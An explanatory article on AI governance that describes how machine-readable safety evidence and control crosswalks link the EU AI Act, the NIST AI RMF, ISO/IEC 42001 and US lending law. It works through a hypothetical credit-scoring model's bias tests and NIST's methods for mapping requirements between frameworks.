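# Machine-readable safety evidence and control crosswalks in AI governance

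## The rules an AI developer answers to and the evidence they ask for

Machine-readable safety evidence consists of records about an AI system, such as test results, logs and signed decisions, in a form that software can process. A control crosswalk is a table that links the requirements in one set of rules to those in another. Supporters of combining the two want developers to record each test once, in a structured file, and then use the crosswalk to find every requirement it helps meet. They hope this will cut repeated paperwork and make safety claims easier to check. The approach comes from computer security, where suppliers have answered to overlapping lists of requirements for decades.

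The hope of avoiding duplicate reporting is older than AI regulation. In the E-Government Act of 2002, part of which appears in the notes to title 44 of the U.S. Code (2024), Congress ordered a study of how federal agencies could integrate the information they hold, so that companies and the public would not have to submit the same information twice. Congress also asked whether software could help them assemble, document and validate their submissions.

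### One bias test, several requests

A hypothetical company builds a credit-scoring model and sells it to banks in the EU and the United States. Before each release, its engineers test for bias by running several thousand past loan applications through the model and comparing the share it would approve in each group. In one test, the model would approve 60 per cent of the men and 51 per cent of the women, a gap of nine percentage points and a ratio of 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85. The engineers record both figures, along with the model version, the data and the threshold they had set beforehand.

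Several people may then ask the company for that result, each in the terms of a different rulebook.

| Who asks | Where the request comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| An EU market surveillance authority | The AI Act, Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Examination of data sets for possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them |
| The same authority | The AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Test procedures and metrics, including for potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed reports |
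| A European bank | The AI Act, Article 13 | Performance for the particular groups on whom the bank will use the model |
| A US bank that follows the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | The framework's outcome Measure 2.11 | Evaluation of fairness and bias, with documented results |
| A certification auditor | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI work | Assessment of impacts on individuals and groups; verification and validation |
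| A US bank's compliance staff | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Evidence that lending does not discriminate by race, sex, age or other protected traits |

The test report would supply much of the evidence needed for each of these, but probably not all of it for any of them. Article 10, for instance, concerns the data sets, so an authority may want to see how the company examined its training data as well as how the finished model treats women. The ISO auditor will care less about the figure of 0.85 than about the procedure that led someone to calculate it.

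### What each regime can compel

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I), is itself such a product, or has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* places it in point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and exempts fraud detection. The company's scoring model is therefore high-risk, but point 5(b) does not cover a fraud detector that it sells to the same bank.

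For the scoring model the company is the "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name. Articles 9 to 15 set out what a provider of a high-risk system owes:

- a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life (Article 9)
- governance of the training, validation and testing data (Article 10)
- technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale (Article 11)
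- automatic logging of events (Article 12)
- instructions that let the customer understand and use the system properly (Article 13)
- a design that lets people oversee the system (Article 14)
- appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets these requirements. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes in its recitals that among Annex III systems, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometrics. So the Act does not require any outsider to look at the credit model's bias test before the first bank uses it. An authority can demand the documentation afterwards, and a provider that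 has neglected its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties under Articles 53 to 55, which don't apply to a narrow credit-scoring model. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

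The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is voluntary guidance with no legal force of its own. It has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each divided into short statements of outcomes. The organisation decides how to reach these outcomes and how far to go. NIST issues no certificates and imposes no penalties. The framework becomes binding when another party requires it, for example when a bank writes it into a supply contract.

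ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is voluntary too, but an organisation can obtain a certificate for it from an outside auditor. The certificate covers the organisation's management system (its policies, assignment of responsibilities, risk assessments and process for correcting problems), not its products. Two companies could hold the same certificate and sell credit models with very different approval ratios, as long as each followed a sound process for deciding what ratio to accept.

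The developers of the most capable models write frontier safety policies. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, and commits to running tests and to applying safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. The company also chooses the thresholds and can revise them, although some laws now require the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it. The credit company has no reason to write one. It faces overlaps among the AI Act's high-risk rules, the two voluntary frameworks and US lending law, whereas a frontier developer mostly faces overlaps among its own policy, the frontier laws and the general-purpose model rules. A crosswalk that works well for one may therefore be of little use to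 the other.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in application. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products, but the European Union postponed both in July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the dates now in force:

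- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: the transparency duties of Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and the start of enforcement for the general-purpose model rules
- 2 December 2026: the end of a transition period for generative systems already on the market before August, whose providers must now mark synthetic content under Article 50(2)
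- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, credit scoring among them
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk systems in the regulated products of Annex I

If the company lawfully places its model on the market before the 2027 date, the high-risk duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model share the exemption. Credit models change often, so a supplier that retrains its model every year will have to judge when retraining amounts to a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

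### Control, evidence, assessment and crosswalk

A control is a stated safeguard or requirement that an organisation or system must meet and that someone can assess. For example, the credit company might require its test team to compare approval rates by sex and by age group before each release, and require a named manager to approve any ratio below 0.80 in writing. Evidence is a record offered to show that a control is met, such as the signed report giving a ratio of 0.85 for version 4.2 of the model.

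Assessment means judging whether the evidence supports the claim. An assessor would check that version 4.2 is the version the banks received, that the applications in the test resemble those of the banks' real applicants, and that the team set the threshold before it saw the result. A crosswalk links requirements across frameworks. One row might connect Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act with Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF, so the company can see that its bias report is probably relevant to both.

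### What "machine-readable" means

Section 3502(18) of title 44 of the U.S. Code defines machine-readable data as data in a format that a computer can easily process without human intervention "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". Congress added this definition in 2019 in legislation on the government's own data, so it places no duty on an AI developer. A federal *Glossary* from the Office of Management and Budget and two partner agencies applies the same wording to files.

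The condition about meaning is easy to overlook and is the harder one to satisfy. If the credit company sends a regulator a structured file with the single entry "bias test: pass", any program can read it, but nobody can tell what passed, because the entry omits the groups compared, the measure, the threshold, the model version and the origin of the data. A scanned copy of the signed report keeps all the meaning for a human reader, but software has to recover it from an image. Language models now do that well, so scans are less of an obstacle than they were, though a misread threshold or a dropped footnote would still change the claim.

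A good file therefore includes a lot of information about the result. The same section of the U.S. Code calls this information metadata, and its examples include source, accuracy, provenance and method of collection. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a family of file formats with places for such details. Two frameworks may still define "bias" differently, so even a file that perfectly preserves what the company's engineers meant can mislead a reader who uses another definition.

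The AI Act also uses the term "machine-readable", in more than one sense. In Article 50(2) it describes the marks that providers must put on synthetic images, sound, video and text. In Article 77, as the European Union amended it in 2026, it applies to compliance records. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, may obtain documentation from the market surveillance authority in accessible language and machine-readable format. An equality body investigating loan refusals could request the credit company's bias report this way. The article doesn't specify a particular format. The same amendments also moved away from uniform documents by withdrawing the Commission's power to impose a template for providers' plans to monitor systems after sale. The Commission must instead offer a voluntary template by September 2027.

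### Three kinds of repeated work

The European Union's recitals to the 2026 amendments list duplicated conformity assessment, testing, documentation and reporting among the burdens that new standards should help companies avoid. The passage concerns AI in regulated products, but the credit company faces the same duplication in documentation, testing and assessment.

A file format directly changes how these documents are written. Today an employee may copy the figure of 0.85 into the AI Act documentation, an ISO audit folder and each bank's questionnaire, then correct every copy when version 4.3 comes out. If the figure is stored in one structured record, software can fill in all the documents and update them together.

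The format of the evidence does not determine whether a second test is necessary. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which carries the consolidated text, data sets must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. A bias test on applicants in Ohio may therefore be of little use to a German bank, however well the company has recorded it. Privacy law is another obstacle. If the company tests for bias by ethnic origin, it may process such sensitive data only under the strict conditions of Article 4a. It must not give other parties access to the data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The company can share the result, but a US customer who wants to repeat the test will need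 other data.

A developer stops being assessed twice only when one assessor accepts another's work, either by agreement or because the law requires it. EU legislation removes some of this duplication. If a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, authorities must treat it as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. If an AI system falls under both a listed product law and Annex III of the AI Act, its provider follows the product law's assessment procedure. No such rule requires a US bank and an ISO auditor to accept each other's assessments of the credit model.

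Legislators can also restrict how regulators use evidence they already hold. One European Union rule covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Authorities may use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. A common file format would let the authorities exchange the information quickly, but they would still need the company's consent to use it.

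## Turning a legal duty into a requirement that can be tested

The credit company's engineers set a threshold for their bias test before they ran it. They had to choose the number themselves, because the AI Act describes qualities that a high-risk system must have and leaves the provider to work out what to measure and how much is enough. Article 15(1), for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Software can't compare a test result with the word "appropriate", so somebody first has to write a more precise requirement.

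### From a clause to a control

To turn the accuracy clause into a control, the company has to answer eight questions. It can find full answers to some of them in the Act, but very little on others.

| Question | What the Act settles | What the credit company might write |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The provider | The company |
| What does it test? | The high-risk AI system | Version 4.2 of the model, with the cut-off score that the banks apply |
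| Which property? | Accuracy | How well the model separates people who repay from people who default |
| Which metric? | Open, but the instructions for use must declare it (Article 15(3)) | The share of defaulters refused, and the share of good payers refused |
| Which threshold? | "Appropriate"; the provider must define it before testing (Article 9(8)) | At least 60 per cent of defaulters and at most 8 per cent of good payers |
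| When? | Before the system goes on the market, with consistent performance afterwards | Before each release, then every quarter on recent loans |
| Who runs the test? | Open; for credit scoring the provider assesses itself | A team that did not build the model |
| What happens on failure? | For a system already on the market: correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20) | Software blocks the release and a named manager decides what to do |

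The choice of metric can matter more than the threshold. Suppose the company tests the model on 1,000 past loans, of which 50 ended in default. The model would have refused 30 of the 50 defaulters and 70 of the 950 people who repaid. It is right in 30 + 880 = 910 cases, or 91 per cent. A program that approves everybody is right in 950 cases, or 95 per cent. Both would pass a control that requires 90 per cent accuracy, and the useless program would score higher. The two metrics in the table avoid this problem, because a program that approves everybody refuses none of the defaulters.

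A published example has the same weakness. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) wrote five controls for a credit-scoring model and stored them in an extended version of OSCAL. One control requires an accuracy of 0.70. The data set describes 1,000 German borrowers, with about 700 in the larger class and 300 in the smaller (a ratio of 0.429). A program that put every borrower in the larger class would therefore match the 70 per cent threshold without having learned anything about credit.

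Article 9(5) leaves the provider even more to decide, because it requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable". In the example above, the model turns away 70 creditworthy people in every 1,000 applicants. A program can count them and compare the count with a limit. The limit depends on what those people lose, whether they can appeal or borrow elsewhere, and how many more defaults the bank would have if it refused fewer of them. Whoever writes the limit into the control is making a policy choice, even if they are an engineer, because the limit divides losses between the bank and its applicants.

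### A US hiring rule in European credit scoring

For bias between men and women, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues set the minimum ratio at 0.8. If the data fall short, the software stops the training run. Their file records the reason for each threshold, and the entry for this one is "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)". The rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies issued that year. If an employer selected people from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally took this as evidence of adverse impact.

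The credit company's model would approve 60 per cent of men, so the rule requires it to approve at least 0.80 × 60 = 48 per cent of women. It would approve 51 per cent, so it passes. If the company had chosen 0.90 instead of 0.80, the minimum would be 54 per cent and the same model would fail. For 10,000 women who apply, the two minimums differ by 600 loans.

It is hard to justify 0.80 from the rule's origin. The agencies used it as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring practices that deserved a closer look. A smaller gap could still count against an employer if it was significant, and an employer with a larger gap could defend its selection method as related to the job. A control that blocks everything below 0.80 and releases everything above it treats this rough screen as a final decision. EU equality law sets no ratio, so a European lender can't defend itself by showing that it reached four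 fifths. The test is whether an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whether the company can justify it objectively.

Lenders are easier to compare when they all report the same familiar ratio. That is a better argument, but it supports publishing the ratio rather than accepting 0.80.

A lender can also pass the ratio test despite a large gap in refusal rates. If it approves 95 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.88, comfortably above the 0.80 threshold. But it refuses 5 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, so women are more than three times as likely to be turned down. After training, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also measure the difference between the two approval rates, which must be below 0.10. This lender would fail that test with a difference of 0.11. A stricter lender that approves 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of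 women would pass on the difference (0.05) but fail on the ratio (0.75). Small changes in the calculation also matter when a result is close to the threshold. The article gives the ratio between the sexes as 0.818 in a table, which would pass, and 0.787 in the text, which would fail.

For age, the same set of controls requires a ratio of only 0.50. If the bank approved 60 per cent of the most favoured age group, it could approve little more than 30 per cent of the least favoured and still pass. The article gives no reason for treating age so differently from sex, and the 1978 guidelines don't justify the difference, because they did not cover age. There may be a good reason, for instance that young people have short credit histories, but someone would have to argue for it.

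The fields that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added for this purpose are still useful. They record the reason for a threshold, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and any consultation with the people affected, so an auditor can see that somebody made a choice. In the first field, the credit company could go beyond naming a rule and state how many more women the model would approve at 0.90 than at 0.80, how many more defaults the banks should expect, and why its risk committee chose one or the other.

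### What a program can test and what it can only record

Accuracy can be measured as a number, but Articles 9 to 15 also contain duties for which a program can only store proof that a person did something. They raise some questions that neither a test nor a record can settle. Most of the articles contain more than one of these, as the credit model shows.

| Article | A program can test | A program can only record | Neither settles |
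|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Whether an error rate stays within its limit | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why | Whether the team overlooked a foreseeable risk |
| 10, data | Missing values, duplicates, the share of each group | Why the team chose these data | Whether the data are representative enough for the intended use |
| 11, documentation | Whether every required part exists and names the right version | Who approved it | Whether the explanations are adequate |
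| 12, logging | Whether each scoring decision produces a log entry | Who reviewed the logs | Whether the chosen events would reveal a new risk |
| 13, instructions | Whether the stated accuracy matches the test report | That the bank received them | Whether loan officers understand them |
| 14, human oversight | Whether the stop command works | Each time an officer overrode the score | Whether officers think for themselves or follow the score |
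| 15, accuracy | Whether the result reaches the threshold | Who set the threshold | Whether the threshold is appropriate |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to list such checks. It divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, then into 48 sub-requirements, and attaches 66 verification activities to them. Thirteen of the activities are tests, which measure how a system behaves. The rest are controls, which examine a process, a document or a safeguard, a narrower use of the word than is usual in compliance work. All seven activities for human oversight are controls.

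Even several of the tests only check whether other testing has been done. One checks whether the developer has exposed the system to extreme loads, and another whether it has carried out adversarial testing. The fairness test requires metrics "applied across protected groups" but doesn't name a metric or a threshold, and none of the 66 activities contains a numerical pass mark. A lender that approved women at 40 per cent of the rate for men could satisfy the wording by measuring the gap. Buscemi and colleagues left this open on purpose. They describe the mapping as a shared reference that each sector can fill in, and they allow other ways of dividing up the duties.

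Their trial with the Swedish truck maker Scania shows how differently companies can fill in the same activity. Scania's system uses AI to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. For the activity on bias in data, the team balanced the kinds of attack in its data set, whereas in credit scoring the activity would concern groups of people. That is a sensible reading for an intrusion detector, but someone who saw only that both companies had completed the "bias detection" activity would learn very little.

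The boundary between testing and recording also depends on how much work an assessor is prepared to do. Buscemi and colleagues classify manual override as a control. A program could test part of it by sending a stop command while the model is running and timing the response. To find out whether loan officers would use the override, an assessor would have to run an experiment, giving them a batch of applications in which some scores are deliberately wrong and counting how many they catch. Assessors can also use language models to test more requirements, for example by having a model flag unclear passages in the instructions for use, although someone then has to decide whether to rely on its output.

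### Automated compliance and open wording

Although so much depends on people, Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems will only be able to comply through algorithms that run throughout their life. Modern systems can contain dozens of models from outside suppliers, and developers change them constantly. By the time a human team finishes its assessment, the version it assessed may no longer exist. Marino and Lane also cite an estimate that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost.

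Marino and Lane propose a pair of programs. An "Inspector" receives information about the system and diagnoses any breach. Its output must be specific, for example naming the faulty data set and the provision it violates, because "non-compliant" alone doesn't show what to repair. A "Mechanic" then alters the data, the model or the documents and calls the Inspector again, repeating both steps until the Inspector finds no breach. The information must cover everything that bears on compliance, be up to date, and be verifiable when it comes from untrusted suppliers. Marino and Lane call verifying information from such suppliers an open problem.

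They worry most about a false pass, where the Inspector clears a system that breaks the rules. They therefore want high precision, meaning that nearly all the systems the Inspector passes should comply. If it passes 50 systems and five are in breach, its precision is 45 / 50 = 90 per cent.

To calculate that figure, someone has to know which five were in breach. This is easy to tell when a log is missing, but whether a system has "an appropriate level of accuracy" depends on the threshold. An Inspector that requires a fairness ratio of 0.80 will pass the credit company's 0.85, while one that requires 0.90 will fail it, and no benchmark can show which is wrong until somebody with authority sets the threshold. The Mechanic makes a poorly chosen threshold more serious, because it keeps adjusting the model and stops once the result clears the threshold.

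The law's vagueness is deliberate, not an oversight that software engineers can correct. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission traced it to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which EU product legislation contains only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to standards. There are good reasons for this. The AI Act's accuracy clause applies to credit scoring, exam marking and border control alike, and a figure that suits one could be absurd for another. A number written into law would also fall behind the technology. And providers could stop improving a system once it reached the legal minimum, whereas a requirement to be accurate enough for the system's purpose makes them think about that purpose.

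Buscemi and colleagues accept that many of the Act's provisions need interpreting case by case, but they note that the same duty may then lead to materially different checks in different companies, sectors and member states. They add that a small provider may not learn that its threshold was too low until an authority objects.

Marino and Lane's argument about speed holds despite the legal objection. If a recession changes who applies for loans, the credit model's error rates may shift within weeks, and a program that checks them every night will detect the change long before an annual review. This works with any threshold, whoever chose it. But a report that reads "Article 15: pass" is a problem, because the check shows only that the model met a figure chosen by the company's risk committee. The report should name the committee and give the date of its decision.

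### Harmonised standards and the right to set thresholds

A harmonised standard carries more weight than a company's own threshold, which is only as strong as the reasons behind it. The Commission requests such standards from private European bodies, in this case the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it meets the matching legal duty, and an authority that disagrees must show why the system falls short. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must prove that it meets the duty without the help of that presumption.

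Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", and the European Commission's draft request to the standards bodies repeats this limit. A system's full compliance with a logging standard therefore does not show that it meets the accuracy requirements.

The first standard for high-risk systems, drafted as prEN 18286, is now complete. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. Five days later the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which is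 how a provider organises its work. ISO/IEC 42001 could not fill this role because the Commission found that it differs fundamentally from the Act in its definition of risk and the purpose of its management system.

EN 18286 can thus help the credit company show that it has a sound procedure for choosing thresholds. It gives no presumption that 0.80 is fair or that 91 per cent is accurate. Its companion on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with acceptable risk but is less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft that went to national members for comment in May 2026.

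The finished standards may not contain many numbers either. The Commission checks that each draft is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, has reproducible tests, sets requirements for the product rather than the company's competence, and avoids interpreting the law. These criteria are difficult to meet together when the law uses the word "appropriate", because a single accuracy figure for every high-risk system would be as crude in a standard as in the Act. Standards are more likely to prescribe how to choose and justify a figure. In February 2025, about a dozen officials went through all the drafts and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

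If the standards fall short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. In its February 2026 reply, it said it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay.

These documents may settle questions of policy, so it matters who writes them. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, and that the public could see neither the experts' affiliations nor the minutes. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. However, it holds no official statistics, and the membership list omits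 professional affiliations. The Commission's seven representatives observe and advise but do not draft the standards.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision that closed the inquiry on 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. None of this binds the standards bodies, so a provider may still follow a method for judging fairness while being unable to learn who devised it.

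### Copyright in the text of standards

A provider that wants to follow a standard usually has to buy it. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists even the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. The experts who contribute to European standards assign the exploitation rights to CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the texts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also sells its standards.

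An open catalogue of controls can reproduce the AI Act and the AI RMF word for word, because both are free to reuse. For ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286, it can safely give only clause numbers and a description in the cataloguer's own words, unless the copyright owner grants a licence. The published mappings already do this. Buscemi and colleagues cite sections of ISO/IEC 42001 by number beside their own summaries, as do Cilla Ugarte and colleagues.

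The EU Court of Justice opened part of this material to the public on 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned it, reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that people must be able to read the law, so an overriding public interest required disclosure. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards.

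The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It accepted in its reply to the Ombudsman that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. On this view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay confidential. At the time, the Journal had not cited any standard for the AI Act. It has since cited EN 18286, so the Commission's reasoning implies that anyone may now request the text.

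The EU's regulation on access to documents leaves copyright rules in force for whatever an institution releases, so a cataloguer who obtained EN 18286 this way could check a summary against it but could not simply paste its clauses into a public file. The judgment does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard has not been cited in the Official Journal for the AI Act. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list its control A.7.4 under "data quality", but a reader who wants to know exactly what A.7.4 requires has to buy the standard.

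## Mapping requirements from one framework to another

The credit company now has controls, each with a test and a threshold. To reuse the test results for other frameworks, its compliance staff have to work out which of those frameworks' requirements each control helps to meet, and record the answer so that an auditor can check it.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for mapping requirements from one framework to another. The method applies both to NIST's own mappings and to those that outside experts submit to NIST. *National OLIR Program* (NIST, 2024) describes the scheme that collects these mappings and puts the relationships between documents into a standard form.

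Many existing mappings say that two items are related without saying how. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a standard that maps its identity governance control to AC-2, the account management control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security and privacy controls. A reader can't tell whether the two controls are equivalent, one is a prerequisite for the other, or they merely overlap. The mapping saves a little searching, but the reader still has to study both documents.

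### Four styles of mapping

Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to begin with the use case: who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it links, in which direction, and how exhaustive it should be. The credit company might write, "Our compliance staff need to know which AI RMF outcomes our AI Act evidence helps to meet." The mapper then chooses one of four styles.

| Style | What each row asserts | When to choose it | Example |
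|---|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | The two items are related in some way | To point readers to further material, or when time is short | Article 10 of the AI Act and Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF |
| Supportive | One item helps to achieve the other, or the two are identical, equivalent or contrary | For items of a similar kind, or of different but closely related kinds | The company's bias test supports Measure 2.11 |
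| Set-theory | How the content of the two items overlaps | For two similar texts, such as successive versions of a standard | The old test procedure lies inside the new one |
| Structural | One item is part of the other | To record the hierarchy within a document | Article 15(1) belongs to Article 15 |

In the supportive style, the mapper can also specify how one item supports another. The bias test is an "example of" a way to achieve Measure 2.11, because a different test could also achieve it. A signature on the test report is "integral to" the documentation under Annex IV, which requires signed reports. Setting the threshold "precedes" the test, because Article 9(8) requires the provider to define it beforehand.

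The supportive style is also the only one of the four with a label for conflict. Suppose a bank's contract requires the company to keep all test data for five years, while Article 4a of the AI Act requires it to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. A supportive mapping can mark the pair as "contrary". The closest label in a set-theory mapping is "intersects with", since both clauses deal with keeping test data, and a reader may take that to mean that complying with one clause helps with the other.

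Structural mappings are the most objective of the four because they copy a document's own layout. They don't show whether an organisation can achieve the parent item without achieving the child item.

Software can turn a mapping in any of the other styles into a plain crosswalk by deleting the relation types, but an expert has to reread each pair to add them.

### The five set-theory relations

Suppose the company's control A requires it to compare approval rates by sex and by age before each release. The table compares A with five requirements a customer might set.

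| Relation of A to B | Requirement B | How much of B the evidence for A covers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Before every release, compare the approval rates of men and women, and of each age group | All of it |
| Superset of | Compare approval rates by sex before each release | All of it |
| Subset of | Compare approval rates by sex, age and disability before each release | The parts on sex and age |
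| Intersects with | Compare approval rates by age and disability before each release | The part on age |
| No relationship | Encrypt stored loan applications | None |

The direction of a subset relationship matters. If A is a subset of B, a company that has evidence only for A needs more evidence to meet B, even though the wording may sound as if B takes care of A.

Mappers also have to state their basis for comparing the two requirements, which NIST calls the rationale. They can compare only the wording (syntactic), the meaning (semantic), or what happens when people carry out the requirements (functional).

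Scarfone and colleagues use two nearly identical sentences to show how comparing wording can give a different result from comparing meaning. Under version 1.1 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, organisations should manage identities and credentials for authorised "devices, users and processes". The matching sentence in NIST's Privacy Framework has "individuals, processes, and devices". The two sentences intersect in wording, since each contains a word that the other lacks. They are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in the two documents, and NIST's published mapping treats them as equal. If users are only some of the individuals, the first sentence is a subset of the second in meaning.

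A functional comparison can match requirements that look different. One rule might require a manager to sign off on each release, and another might require software to block any release without a manager's signature. Both rules prevent unsigned releases from reaching a bank.

The mapper chooses the rationale for comparing two requirements and may record several for the same pair. Two competent mappers can therefore record different relations for the same pair without either being wrong. OSCAL also uses the set-theory relations, so OSCAL files have the same ambiguity unless they include the rationale.

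### Why mappings do not chain

Software can infer a mapping from A to C using the mappings from A to B and B to C, but only for a few combinations of relationships. For example, if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided that both mappings use the same basis for comparison.

It fails when B contains all of A but only overlaps with C. Suppose A requires tests by sex and age, and B requires tests by sex, age and disability. Each version of C below overlaps with B.

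| C requires tests by | What B and C share | Relation of A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Disability and ethnic origin | Disability | No relationship |
| Age and ethnic origin | Age | Intersects with |
| Sex, age and ethnic origin | Sex and age | Subset of |

The two known relations rule out only that A equals or contains C. Evidence for A might be useless for C or cover a large part of it, and nobody can tell which without reading A and C side by side. Supportive mappings have a similar problem. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way as B supports C.

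*Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared chaining with three other methods of linking attacker techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to tasks that protect the software supply chain. One chain led from "unsecured credentials" through an SP 800-53 control and a task in NIST's secure development framework to "automated security scanning tools". The other methods were asking a language model, going through ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and reading 106 reports on three well-known attacks.

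The four methods produced 4,458 different candidate links. Agreement between them was 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Hamer and colleagues kept the 251 links that at least three methods had found. The low agreement is a good reason not to rely on a chained link alone, though it doesn't show that chaining was the weakest method. Of 125 possible routes for a chain between the two frameworks, only 17 had data that the researchers could join from end to end. For 101 of the others, a manual check found no data to build a chain.

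### Hub catalogues

A hub catalogue is a master list of controls, and mappers link each framework to it once. Mapping n frameworks directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings, so 10 frameworks need 45 direct mappings but only 10 with a hub. Adding an eleventh framework takes ten more direct mappings or one more hub mapping. Open Security Architecture's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* uses SP 800-53 as the hub, which replaces 210 direct mappings with 21.

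The saving depends on chaining, because every connection between two frameworks runs through a hub control. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which links the AI RMF to the organisation's own catalogue, shows what can go wrong. Three outcomes of the AI RMF are each a "subset of" the same hub control, RSK-01, on having a risk management programme:

- Govern 1.3 concerns deciding how much risk management is necessary, given the organisation's tolerance for risk.
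- Govern 1.4 concerns establishing the risk management process through transparent policies.
- Govern 1.5 concerns monitoring the process and reviewing it periodically.

A company that decided once how much risk management it needed and never reviewed that decision could meet Govern 1.3 but fail Govern 1.5. Software that follows the hub links would still connect the two requirements, and both rows have the highest strength score. Two requirements that both lie inside a hub control can have any of the five relations to each other.

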